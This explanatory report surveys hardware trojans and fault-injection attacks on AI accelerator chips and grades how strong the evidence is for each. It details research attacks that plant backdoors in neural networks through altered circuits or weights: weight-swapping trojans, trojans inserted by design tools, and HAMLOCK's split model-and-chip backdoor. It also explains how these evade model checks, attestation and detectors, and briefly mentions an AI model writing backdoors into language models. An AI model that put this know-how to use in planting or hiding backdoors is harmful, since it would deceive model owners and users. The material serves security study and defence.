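# Hardware trojans and thermal fault-injection attacks on AI accelerator chips: what is documented and what remains speculative

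## How chips are made, how they fail and what an attacker can reach

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying numbers and adding the products. Examples include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and accelerator designs loaded onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits its owner can reconfigure. Hardware security researchers study two main ways of corrupting these chips below the software level. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits, made during design or manufacture. Fault injection makes a correctly built chip compute or store something wrong without changing its circuits. Thermal fault injection does this by heating all or part of the chip, and voltage glitching does it by briefly disturbing the supply voltage.

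Most of what engineers know about hardware trojans and thermal fault injection comes from older work on general-purpose processors and cryptographic chips. In their survey *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024) conclude that much of this knowledge also applies to chips that run trained networks, though accelerators are often harder to attack.

### Inside the server

An accelerator is one part of a server. Its compute die (the piece of silicon with the arithmetic units) does the multiplications, and memory close by holds the model's weights, the numbers set by training. According to NVIDIA's technical description, Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell GPUs, has two compute dies with 336 billion transistors between them and up to 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked inside the same package as the dies. Many workstation GPUs instead use GDDR6, memory that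 sits in separate packages on the circuit board. A person with a probe can reach the wires between two packages far more easily than the wires inside one. Lee and colleagues note that some GPU security designs treat HBM as trusted for this reason.

A host processor runs the operating system, prepares the data and sends work to the accelerator. In a Rubin server, the host processor is NVIDIA's Vera chip, which has up to 1.5 TB of its own memory. An attacker who takes over the host may not need to attack the accelerator, because the data pass through the host first.

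Small processors on the accelerator run firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. Secure boot starts from unchangeable code on the chip and checks that firmware is signed before running it. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. As soon as the GPU has power, a dedicated security processor starts from read-only memory. The host's driver then sends it a cryptographic signature and the location of a firmware image. The security processor checks the signature and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the larger program that manages the GPU.

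A customer can also ask the GPU for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it is and what it is running. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examines the version in the H100, a data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation. The attestation covers the device's identity, firmware measurements and security settings, and the signing key traces back to secrets fixed in the silicon at manufacture. It does not describe the circuits, so a chip with a trojan in its arithmetic units could pass secure boot and return a valid attestation.

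Voltage regulators on the board reduce the server's supply voltage to the roughly one volt that the transistors need, and deliver hundreds of amperes. Firmware reads temperature sensors on and around the die, and slows the clock or shuts the chip down if the chip gets too hot. Regulators commonly accept commands from firmware or management software, so anyone who controls either may be able to change the voltage without opening the case.

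### From licensed block to data centre

NVIDIA's *Proxy Statement for the 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) describes a strategy of using outside suppliers in every phase of manufacturing, including wafer fabrication, assembly, testing and packaging. Some of NVIDIA's direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors, so a GPU can pass through several more companies before it reaches its users.

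The designer of a large chip usually starts by licensing finished designs for common functions, such as a memory interface, from other firms. It combines these licensed blocks with its own circuits. Software tools turn the combined design into a layout of gates and wires, which a foundry prints onto silicon wafers. Someone could alter the chip at any of these steps.

| Step | Who does the work | What a dishonest party could change |
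|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | Outside block vendors | Circuits hidden inside a block |
| Design and layout | The designer's staff, contractors, suppliers of design software | Any part of the design |
| Adding test circuits | Specialist contractors | Any part of the design, since they see all of it |
| Fabrication | Foundry | Transistors and wires, within the finished layout |
| Packaging and testing | Packaging and test companies | Which die goes into the package; the test results |
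| Board and server assembly | Board makers, server makers | Extra components, firmware, regulator settings |
| Delivery and operation | Distributors, integrators, data-centre staff | Firmware, settings, components on the board |

Researchers disagree about who might insert a trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) suspects block vendors and test-circuit contractors but trusts the design software and the company that assembles the design. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) also considers compromised design software, outside designers and a malicious employee on the designer's own team. A method that works under the first set of assumptions may be useless under the second, because the tool that runs the check could itself be compromised.

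A foundry has less freedom than a block vendor because it receives a finished layout and has to work within it. According to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019), it could add, substitute or remove circuitry, but the hard part of adding is finding empty space among the existing transistors and then a free route for a wire to the target signal. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) considers a foundry or block vendor that makes an accelerator's multiply-and-add unit degrade early, so that the chip passes its tests when new but makes errors later. The paper assumes that the designer runs the final tests, so the attack has to get past the designer. Outside suppliers also take part in testing NVIDIA's chips, which makes this assumption somewhat optimistic in NVIDIA's case.

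### Triggers and payloads

Most trojans have a trigger, which waits for a condition, and a payload, which then acts. In the designs that Lee and colleagues collected, payloads change a weight or the result of a calculation, disturb the clock, leak information or waste power. Designs that have no trigger and act all the time are rare, since ordinary testing would probably expose them. The few that exist limit the damage to certain input images.

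The simplest trigger monitors N wires and fires when they carry one particular combination of zeros and ones out of 2^N possibilities. If a tester feeds the wires R random combinations a second, the average wait is 2^N / R seconds. At a billion combinations a second, a 24-bit trigger fires after about 17 milliseconds on average, a 32-bit trigger after 4.3 seconds, and a 48-bit trigger after a little over three days. A 64-bit trigger takes about 585 years, and an hour of testing has roughly one chance in five million of setting it off.

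Testing a thousand copies of the chip in parallel cuts the 585 years to about seven months, but an attacker can cancel that gain by adding ten wires to the trigger, because each wire doubles the testing time and ten multiply it by 1,024. An attacker can also save wires by using a trigger that requires a sequence of values. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* describes this kind of trigger alongside the simple one. Two given 32-bit values in successive clock cycles are as rare as a single given 64-bit value, but detecting them takes half as many wires.

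The extra circuit in a real chip can be easier or harder to find than this arithmetic suggests. Test engineers can load chosen values into internal registers as well as apply random inputs, and they can look for the circuit itself instead of waiting for it to act. But the signals inside an accelerator are far from random. Weights cluster near zero and control signals follow a regular schedule, so an attacker who knows the design may find a combination of values on a fairly small number of wires that almost never occurs in normal operation. The attacker must still be able to produce that combination on demand. Many published designs use a rare data value or an unusual input to the network, which assumes that the attacker can submit inputs to the finished system.

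### Why low voltage and heat cause errors

Fault injection exploits the fact that a digital chip works to a deadline. Registers hold bits, and the gates between them compute new bits from the old ones. At every tick of the clock each register stores whatever value is on its input. That value has to arrive a short time before the tick and stay steady, and engineers call this interval the setup time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, an introduction to fault injection, write the condition as an inequality. Without a small correction for clock signals that reach two registers at slightly different moments, it comes to this:

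clock period ≥ register delay + logic delay + setup time

The register delay is the time a register takes to output its new value after a clock tick, and the logic delay is the time a signal takes to travel the slowest path through the gates. *Do Not Trust Power Management* (2024) rearranges the terms to isolate the logic delay, which makes the attacker's opportunity easier to see. A one-gigahertz chip has a clock period of 1,000 picoseconds. If the register delay and the setup time are 50 picoseconds each, the logic may take up to 900. If its slowest path takes 850, the chip has 50 picoseconds to spare. Slowing that path by 6% raises its delay to 901 picoseconds, and the value arrives one picosecond too late.

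The register may then store the wrong value. It may also store the right one, because the slowest path matters only in cycles when the data cause a signal to travel along it, and a late bit does no harm if it equals the bit before. A value that changes almost exactly at the tick can also leave the register in a state between zero and one, called metastability, which Liu and colleagues compare to a ball on a hilltop that may roll down either side. Unless something later in the machine catches it, a wrong stored value becomes silent data corruption, a wrong result that no error check reports.

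Low voltage slows the gates. The textbook formula for a simple gate's delay, which Liu and colleagues reproduce, has the supply voltage minus the transistor's threshold voltage (the level at which it switches on) in the denominator, so a small drop in supply causes a proportionally larger increase in delay. With illustrative figures of 1 volt for the supply and 0.3 volts for the threshold, a 5% drop makes the gate about 10% slower. The path in the example above would fail well before its gates slowed that much.

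Heat slows gates too, mainly because charge moves less freely through warm silicon, although some modern chips running at low voltage get faster as they warm. *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) lists both overheating and low voltage as causes of missed setup times, and adds that heat alters the contents of several kinds of memory cell, including the DRAM used as main memory. Silicon takes far longer than a clock cycle to warm up, so an attacker with a heater cannot target a single instruction, as an attacker with a well-timed voltage dip sometimes can.

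Some faults don't involve missed deadlines. A laser can flip a bit directly, and Rowhammer flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, which makes cells lose their charge. Many memories store extra bits, called ECC, that let them detect or correct small errors.

A chip can also monitor its own timing. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) describes a small circuit that matches a chain of delays to the clock in normal operation and then compares the two in every cycle. A change in voltage or temperature, or an electromagnetic pulse, shifts the delays and triggers an alarm in the same cycle. The test chip detected all three, as well as all twelve types of clock disturbance the researchers listed. They made the chip in a 65-nanometre process, many generations older than those used for current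 accelerators, but their software is meant to produce the circuit for any process.

A fault's effect on a neural network depends heavily on where it occurs. Lee and colleagues explain that networks generally tolerate small random errors, with exceptions such as errors in the highest exponent bit of a floating-point number. An attacker gains more from a few chosen errors than from many random ones. In a chip that serves a finished model, a corrupted weight is worse than a transient arithmetic error because it can stay in memory and affect every later request.

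Fault injection is easy to confuse with side-channel attacks because both can involve heat, power and electromagnetic fields. In a side-channel attack, an observer infers data from physical traces of computation, such as heat or power use, without changing anything. Recording an accelerator's power draw to work out how many layers a model has is a side-channel attack, while disturbing the power so that the model answers wrongly is fault injection. Accelerators are difficult side-channel targets in one respect, because hundreds or thousands of arithmetic units run at once and their signals mix. Much of the work that Lee and colleagues review therefore recovers a model's general structure but not its individual weights. An attacker may also be able to use fault injection to recover a weight, by comparing a correct result with a faulty one and calculating the weight from the difference.

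### Four levels of access

The most distant attacker rents time on a cloud machine and can run programs there but has no other privileges. This attacker could in principle use Rowhammer, which needs only memory accesses. Researchers have also shown that when several customers share one FPGA, one customer's circuit can disturb the power supply enough to cause errors in another's neural network.

Someone who administers the machine controls its operating system and drivers, and can install firmware and change settings. Employees of a cloud company may have this access legitimately, and an intruder can gain it. It also gives them some control over the chip's physical operation, because processors let software adjust their frequency and voltage to save energy. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used those controls to inject faults without attaching any instrument to the device.

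An attacker with physical access to the machine can heat a chip package, glitch a supply line or fit an interposer, a small board placed between a memory module and its socket to read or alter the traffic. Liu and colleagues put the price of equipment at $50 to $600 for voltage and clock glitching, $4,000 to more than $10,000 for electromagnetic pulses, and $500 to more than $50,000 for lasers. These prices come largely from tools for attacking small controllers and embedded processors, and equipment for attacking a large GPU may well cost more. In a data centre, physical security is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of the equipment.

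The last level covers anyone who alters the chip before delivery, including the block vendors, contractors, foundries and others in the table above. They may never come near the data centre but, depending on the trojan, may still need an ordinary way to send it an input.

Vendors design their protections around levels like these. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to keep a customer's data secret from the cloud provider. Gu and colleagues report that it is designed to protect against an attacker who administers the machine and can tap the connection between host and GPU. It does not cover an attacker who opens the GPU's package to probe the wires between the cores and the HBM, because such probing is considered highly impractical. For the same reason, the H100 does not encrypt its HBM while it runs. Attacks that only stop the machine are also outside the mode's scope. Because the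 protection depends on code and keys inside the GPU, it can offer little protection against someone who altered the GPU at the factory.

### Five grades of evidence

Published claims about these attacks range from measurements on working GPUs to accusations that nobody has documented. Five grades keep them apart.

- *Shown on data-centre hardware*: someone carried out the attack on an accelerator or server of a kind that operators install in data centres.
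- *Shown on other hardware*: the attack worked on a real device of another sort, such as a workstation GPU, a phone processor or an FPGA on a laboratory bench.
- *Simulated*: the attack worked in a computer model of the circuit, the memory or the network, and nobody carried it out on a physical device.
- *Tried without success*: researchers attempted the attack on real hardware and it failed.
- *Alleged*: someone asserts that an attack took place or that a backdoor exists, and has published no evidence that others can check.

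The grades measure how close the evidence comes to a working data centre, not how much harm each attack could do. A simulated trojan might be devastating if anyone built it, while a fault on a data-centre GPU might spoil one answer in a million. A failed attempt also doesn't prove that an attack is impossible. Lee and colleagues describe an attempt to recover a model from the physical emissions of a commercial accelerator for small devices. It did not fully succeed even on very basic networks, but they still consider the attack a real threat because better analysis of the same signals might recover more.

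Allegations that an attack took place need separate treatment. *A survey of Digital Manufacturing Hardware and Software Trojans* (2023) cites the best-known example, the "Long Hack", an allegation that rogue manufacturers had modified computer motherboards in the supply chain. An experiment can show that such a modification would work, but proving that someone made one requires producing an altered board.

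## A trojan that replaces model weights inside an accelerator

Chip companies usually finish an accelerator before anyone has trained the models it will run, and a different company often owns those models. Someone who hides a trojan in the design can't yet know which weights to attack. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues (2024), in *Evil from Within*, solved this problem with a trojan that the attacker programs after the chip is in use. They built it into a commercial accelerator design and made a traffic-sign classifier mistake stop signs for right-of-way signs. The altered weights existed only inside the accelerator, so the model file and the software were unchanged.

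The attack has four stages. An insider or supplier adds the trojan, with its memory empty, to the accelerator's design. Once the chip is in a working product, the attacker obtains a copy of the model and calculates which weights to change. The attacker then loads the new values into the trojan, and the chip substitutes them whenever it runs that model. Different people could carry out different stages. An attacker might also put the trojan in every car of one type and program it in only a few.

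### Finding a backdoor small enough to store

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, in this case a square patch on a picture of a stop sign. An earlier method that the researchers used for comparison needed more than a thousand changed weights for a small patch. A trojan has little room for stored values, so they looked for the smallest change that would work. If θ stands for the original weights and δ for the changes, as few entries of δ as possible should differ from zero while two conditions hold for pictures of stop signs:

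- with weights θ + δ, the network classifies the plain picture as "stop";
- with weights θ + δ, it classifies the same picture with the patch as "right of way".

The attacker doesn't need the original training data. The researchers instead used 30 photographs they took of stop signs in their own city. They changed only the network's last layer. They first worked out which neuron feeding that layer the patch could influence most, then designed the patch to excite it strongly, so that altering a few connections in the last layer would turn that signal into the wrong answer. To find those alterations, they trained the layer further on the photographs, with and without the patch, using a penalty to discourage unnecessary changes. They then applied the changes from largest to smallest, stopping when the patch fooled the network on 90% of new pictures.

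The choice of penalty greatly affected how many stored weights the backdoor changed. A penalty on the number of changed weights produced a backdoor with only two changes, but they were large, and accelerators usually store weights at reduced precision. In an eight-bit format, 256 evenly spaced levels cover the range from the smallest weight to the largest. Suppose the weights run from −0.1 to 0.1, and the backdoor raises one of them to 0.3. The range doubles, so the levels move apart and nearly every other weight gets a new stored value. In the experiment, this effect turned the two changes into 43,739 after conversion. A penalty on the total size of the changes produced a backdoor with seven changes, and it still had seven after conversion.

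That result used a patch covering 6.25% of the image. With a patch covering 1%, the same method needed 617 changes, so making the patch less conspicuous requires a larger trojan. Even a face-recognition model with more than ten million weights in its last layer needed only five changes, though with a patch covering 7% of the image. The backdoors also survived moderate retraining. In most of the combinations the researchers tested, the patch still worked about 90% of the time after 20 more rounds of training.

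### Swapping the weights on their way into the chip

The target was the Deep Learning Processing Unit (DPU) from Xilinx, now part of AMD, which customers load onto an FPGA. The researchers ran it on a ZCU104 development board. Xilinx publishes the design in encrypted form, but the encryption standard has known weaknesses that let an attacker recover the design, alter it and encrypt it again.

The DPU never holds a whole model. For each block of weights, the host processor sends a memory address, and the DPU copies the block from that address into an on-chip buffer and calculates with it. The DPU has no record of which model or layer a block belongs to, so the trojan sits in the loading circuit and identifies its targets by comparing each address with a short stored list. A match triggers the payload, a switch that writes stored values into the buffer in place of some of the incoming weights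 before any calculation starts. The arithmetic units then compute correctly with the wrong weights. While the list is empty, all data pass through unchanged.

Comparing addresses takes little circuitry, but an address identifies a place in memory rather than a model. Warnecke and colleagues describe their trojan as dormant whenever another model runs. However, if that model loaded its weights from the same address, the trojan would presumably overwrite them too.

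On the board, seven changes no longer gave 90% success, because the conversion to eight bits had weakened the backdoor. The researchers settled on 30 changes, and the patch then worked 78.15% of the time. Beyond 40 changes, the rate levelled off at about 83%. In the paper's 2023 preprint, Warnecke and colleagues report 94.42% accuracy on ordinary pictures, compared with 94.49% for the clean eight-bit model. The trojan enlarged the accelerator's circuit by 0.24% and didn't slow it down.

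The paper gives the share of changed weights as 0.069%, which fits the last layer's total of about 44,000 weights. The earlier layers of the network, a VGG-16, hold well over ten million more, so the share of the whole model is at most a few in a million. The trojan replaces weights in 16-byte lines, and 30 lines take up 480 bytes.

This result belongs in the grade *shown on other hardware*, but it leaves out the hidden mechanism that a trojan in a manufactured chip needs to receive its values. The researchers didn't build one, because they could load the values by updating the FPGA's configuration.

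### Why checks on the model and the software find nothing

An operator can compare the model file with a trusted copy, inspect the weights in main memory, or run a tool that searches models for backdoors, but all three checks examine the clean model. Secure boot and attestation cover firmware and settings, which are also clean. An accuracy test on the chip does use the altered weights, but they lower accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points, whereas the conversion to eight bits had already lowered it by about three.

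Comparing the chip's answers with those of the same eight-bit model running in software can expose the attack. Warnecke and colleagues expect this to take many comparisons, and it wouldn't reveal the patch. Comparing the network's raw scores instead of its final answers might work faster. The altered weights are used in the calculation for every picture, and integer arithmetic should give the same result on the chip and in software, so even an ordinary picture could produce a small difference. The method would be less reliable on GPUs, where rounding differs slightly between types of chip even without tampering. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes how to exploit those differences to make one model answer differently on different GPUs without a trojan.

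An operator could also shuffle the order of the weights before sending them to the chip. The trojan would then put its values in the wrong places and the backdoor would fail, but the operator still wouldn't know the trojan was there. Finding it would otherwise require searching the circuit itself, which for a manufactured chip means imaging it layer by layer.

### FINN-Tro and trojans inserted by design tools

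The attack in *Evil from Within* requires editing an accelerator's design. Many engineers who use FPGAs generate the design from the trained network with a tool instead of writing it by hand. Anyone who controls the tool can add a trojan to every design it produces. Researchers had earlier modified an open-source tool of this general type to insert circuits that waste energy, add delay or weaken encryption. *Revisiting Black-Hat HLS* offers a way to detect one kind of insertion, fake operations that drain a device's battery.

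*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) applies the idea to FINN, an open-source tool that gives each layer of a network its own circuit. FINN first chooses a hardware version of each layer, then generates C++ code for it, and other software turns the code into a circuit. The attack marks the last layer in the first step and adds the trojan's code in the second. The attacker could be a rogue developer or someone who has compromised part of the tool's supply chain. They don't need to see the model or its training data.

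This trojan changes the model's output scores, not its weights. The last layer produces one score for each class, and a final circuit picks the highest. The trojan holds back the scores, changes them and then passes them on. Its trigger is a counter with two modes. In periodic mode it fires on every Nth input, and in persistent mode it fires on the Nth input and stays on. One payload adds a large number to one class's score, another swaps the scores of two classes, and a third subtracts a large number from one class's score.

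The researchers tested all six combinations on a PYNQ-Z1, a small FPGA board, with N set to 5. One network classified handwritten digits and the other sorted small colour photographs into ten classes.

| Payload | Trigger mode | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean design) | – | 92.96% | 84.19% |
| Add to one class | Periodic | 76.20% | 69.80% |
| Add to one class | Persistent | 10.12% | 10.00% |
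| Swap two classes | Periodic | 89.67% | 81.38% |
| Swap two classes | Persistent | 74.74% | 68.97% |
| Subtract from one class | Periodic | 91.43% | 83.29% |
| Subtract from one class | Persistent | 84.33% | 78.84% |

Most of these numbers follow from simple arithmetic. If the trojan forces every answer to a single class, a network with ten classes is right about 10% of the time. If it does so for one input in five, accuracy on the digits should be about 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 10%, or 76%, which matches what Ahmed and colleagues measured. Any user would soon notice an accelerator that gives the same answer to everything. The periodic subtraction, which lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points, would be much easier to overlook.

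The trojan increased the number of logic elements by up to 6.7% in the small digit network and 2.5% in the larger one. These relative increases are much larger than in *Evil from Within*, partly because these accelerators are so small. Speed fell by no more than about 3.5%, and estimated power use changed by at most 11 milliwatts.

FINN checks its output against the original model, but the check uses a single input and resets the circuit each time, so a counter that fires on the fifth input never counts past one. Running five inputs in a row without a reset would have exposed this version. An attacker could respond with a larger N. At the speeds measured on the board, a 40-bit counter would take 17 days to fill if the inputs were digits and more than 17 years if they were photographs. A counter needs no input from the attacker, but the attacker has little control over when it fires.

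A tool that compared the finished circuit's logic with the model, instead of only running examples, could in principle find the added code however long the counter was. Detectors trained to spot trojans in circuit diagrams look less promising. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) describes a program that tests such detectors by automatically inserting trojan-like circuits into designs of realistic size. Leading machine-learning detectors missed them. *CITADEL* (2026) uses language models for the same purpose, since writing realistic trojans by hand is laborious.

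### What the attacker has to have

*Evil from Within* requires more of the attacker than FINN-Tro does. The attacker needs access to the accelerator's design, then a copy of the model, then a way to reach the finished device. Warnecke and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and envisage nation states and large organisations as the attackers. The attack is easier on an FPGA, because an attacker who can change its configuration can insert the trojan after delivery.

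An attacker who can copy the weights from a device and load data into it may well be able to change the weights in its memory without a trojan. The trojan is therefore useful mainly when the owner checks the model carefully, or when the attacker can read the model but not overwrite it. As the preprint points out, the trojan attacks one model at a time, and a changed model may require new values and another visit to the device.

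Both experiments used small image classifiers on FPGA boards. Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*. They built six trojans that tamper with the weights of LeNet-5, a very small network. The trojans reduced its accuracy gradually, to as little as 15.2%, and added at most 136 logic elements. These results are strong evidence that a trojan can corrupt a network with little added logic, but weaker evidence about data-centre chips. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their attack would carry over easily to manufactured chips such as Google's TPU, because its architecture resembles the DPU's. The resemblance makes the claim plausible, but they neither altered a TPU nor manufactured a chip.

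### A language model spread over many GPUs

Targeting a large language model would change the problem in several ways, starting with how many values the trojan must store. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write backdoors directly into the weights of three language models with roughly 0.8 to 3 billion weights each. In 17 of 18 sessions it ended up changing the final layer, and one of its two methods altered the weights of a single neuron. In many current language models, a standard neuron has three sets of weights, each as long as the model's internal width. With a width of 16,384, typical of a very large model, that makes about 49,000 weights, or 98 kilobytes at two bytes each. This is about 200 times what the traffic-sign trojan stored, but far less than the tens of megabytes of fast memory on a data-centre GPU. The AI model's other method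 changes a whole matrix of weights, which a trojan couldn't store as a short list.

Finding the weights would probably be harder than storing them. Operators split a large model across many GPUs, so each chip handles only part of it. A trojan in the GPU's design would be present in every copy, but the attacker would have to know which chip holds the target weights or program the trojan in all of them. The weights' addresses can also change whenever the software allocates memory differently. A trojan that recognized the weights by their values would avoid that problem but need more circuitry. Warnecke and colleagues also simplified their test by using a DPU with a single data port, whereas a GPU reads its memory through many channels at once. A GPU trojan might need a copy of its circuit on each channel, and the copies would have to work together without delaying the data.

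A cloud operator may also replace its models often and move them between machines, so the attacker would need a lasting way to send new values to chips inside a data centre. But the chips reread most or all of a language model's active weights for each new piece of text, so a successful replacement would affect the whole answer.

No published experiment appears to have tested a weight-replacing trojan on a large language model, on one GPU or many, though some work comes close. Ahmed and colleagues cite trojans designed for accelerators that run transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The rewired adders in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* reduced the accuracy of transformer models by 14% on average after four simulated years, and that of image networks by 51%, but that attack wears out the arithmetic units and does not change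 the weights. Das, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference*, list trojans among the threats to language-model accelerators and propose defences, but do not build or test a trojan.

Claims about GPUs can sound more certain than this evidence warrants. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) states that trojans in GPUs or TPUs can insert backdoors and extract information, but cites only one source, from 2021. The argument that a trojan could replace weights in a data-centre GPU is still an extrapolation from FPGA boards. That may change soon. Swarup Bhunia, who co-wrote the HAMLOCK paper on dividing a backdoor between a model and a chip, said in Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) that the group was already developing attacks on language models.

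## HAMLOCK: a backdoor divided between a model and a chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) puts most of the backdoor in the model, whereas a trojan that leaves the model untouched has to hold all of it in its own circuits. The researchers altered one to three neurons so that a small patch on a picture makes them give unusually high values, and designed a hardware trojan that reads those values and changes the answer. The altered model classifies patched pictures correctly on a chip without the trojan, and the trojan has no signal to respond to if the model is unaltered. The team presented the attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026.

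*Hu-Fu* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2018) split an attack this way before HAMLOCK did. It appeared in the same year as *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, which by its own account introduced hardware trojans for neural networks. Li, Yu and colleagues trained some of a network's weights to give wrong answers, then trained the remaining weights to correct them. A circuit in the chip's adders could switch the correcting weights off. The network was 91.78% accurate on small colour photographs when the circuit was idle, almost as good as a clean network, but it confused aeroplanes and cars 92.6% of the time when the circuit was active. The hidden part took up five of the nine weights in each three-by-three filter, and the simplest trigger was a wire to a pin on the chip. HAMLOCK changes far less of the model, and its attacker only needs to show the device a picture.

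### Turning a patch into a signal

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, then adds up the products and a constant. The one-neuron version of HAMLOCK uses a neuron in the first layer, which receives the pixels directly. The attacker sets the neuron's weights to zero everywhere except under the patch, so the rest of the picture has no effect on it. The remaining weights have to match the patch, which the attacker can achieve by changing the weights or by choosing the patch's colours to suit them.

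For example, a neuron with weights of 2, −2, 2 and −2 and a constant of −3 can detect a patch of four pixels with brightness 1, 0, 1 and 0. The patch produces 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, while a plain grey area of brightness 0.5 produces 0 − 3 = −3. The value is positive only if the picture closely resembles the patch at that spot.

The trojan can detect the signal without doing any arithmetic. Amgain and colleagues used 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the digits. If the threshold is zero, the trojan reads only the sign bit. It presumably has to do this before the next step, which in many networks replaces negative values with zero. For other thresholds, it compares the exponent with a fixed number. The exponent alone distinguishes 3 (1.5 × 2¹) from 48 (1.5 × 2⁵).

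An inspector who examined the first layer neuron by neuron might notice the altered one. The researchers therefore made a second version, with one altered neuron in each of three randomly chosen layers. Neurons in deeper layers don't receive the pixels directly, so they ran 100 pictures through the network with and without the patch. They picked neurons that the network could do without and that responded differently when the patch was present, then adjusted the weights to widen the difference. The trojan fires only when all three neurons' values pass their thresholds, so an ordinary picture is unlikely to set it off.

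### Changing the answer

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier gives a patched picture of a stop sign these scores, and the attacker wants it to choose "right of way":

| Class | Score on an honest chip | Score with the trojan |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Speed limit | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Right of way | 1.5 | 12.5 |

The trojan adds 11 to the last score. Amgain and colleagues set the bias at 1.1 times the highest score they saw on a small set of clean pictures, so this example assumes a highest score of 10. Without the patch, the trojan adds nothing and the model outputs "stop".

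HAMLOCK's published circuit adds a number to the score's exponent, which is simpler than a full floating-point addition. Adding 3 to the exponent multiplies the score by eight, so 1.5 becomes 12 and "right of way" still wins. But the same operation would make a negative score more negative, so a dependable payload would have to handle negative scores differently.

The trigger can also be more complex. In a preliminary test, the researchers required two patches, one in each bottom corner of the picture. The trigger always worked with both patches and never with only one. They also describe triggers that need several patches in a fixed order, or that wait until the chip has processed a certain number of inputs.

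### Success with one neuron and with three

The researchers tested four image datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB), small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs in 1,000 classes (ImageNet). The patch was three by three pixels. The ranges in the table cover the two ways of matching weights and patch.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy lost, one neuron (points) | Accuracy lost, three neurons (points) | Attack success, one neuron | Attack success, three neurons |
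|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.1–0.4 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |
| GTSRB | VGG-16 | 0.1–1.0 | 0.8 | 100% | 96.8% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2 | 100% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 0.2–1.7 | 1.8 | 100% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.3–1.1 | 1.3 | 100% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 2.3–2.6 | 2.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.9–2.6 | 0.8 | 100% | 97.0% |

Without the trojan, the altered models put patched pictures in the attacker's class at most 0.6% of the time. Someone who downloaded such a model and had nothing to compare it with would have little reason to suspect it. An owner who knew the original accuracy could more easily notice the loss of two or three points on ImageNet.

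On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the three-neuron version needed only five sample pictures to reach 70% success, and 500 raised it to 98%. Spreading the signal over nine neurons instead of three brought success to 97.7%, but accuracy on clean pictures fell to 89.3%.

These results count as *simulated* because Amgain and colleagues designed the circuits in detail but did not manufacture a chip. There is physical evidence for half of the trojan, its payload, which resembles the one Ahmed and colleagues ran on an FPGA board. Ahmed and colleagues list triggers that respond to the input as future work.

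### The size of the added circuits

The area and power figures are estimates from synthesis, in which design software translates a circuit description into the standard gates of a particular manufacturing process. The figures here are for a 45-nanometre process, many generations older than those used for current accelerators.

| Accelerator | Area without trojan (µm²) | Added area, one / three neurons | Power without trojan (mW) | Added power, one / three neurons |
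|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 95,044 | 0.08% / 0.10% | 0.70 | 1.14% / 3.39% |
| LeNet | 157,554 | 0.05% / 0.06% | 51.60 | 0.02% / 0.05% |
| ResNet-18 | 2,840,087 | 0.003% / 0.004% | 186.70 | 0.004% / 0.01% |

The trojan is the same size in all three designs, about 71 square micrometres for one neuron and 100 for three, so its percentage of the area depends on the size of the accelerator. VGG-16 is the largest of the networks, but its accelerator is the smallest because it reuses the same circuits for many layers. This is why its figure is 3.39%, much higher than the 0.01% in the paper's abstract. On a data-centre GPU, with a die of several hundred square millimetres, 100 square micrometres would be less than a millionth of the area, though a trojan for a GPU would probably need more circuitry.

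### Why tests of the model fail

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, looks for backdoors by calculating, for each class, the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures of every other class to it. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the model probably has a backdoor. HAMLOCK's patch doesn't change the assigned class until the trojan acts, so the search finds no unusually small patch. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), trains a detector on the outputs of many clean and backdoored models for a few carefully chosen inputs. HAMLOCK's model produces outputs like a clean model's, and the paper explicitly excludes hardware trojans from its scope.

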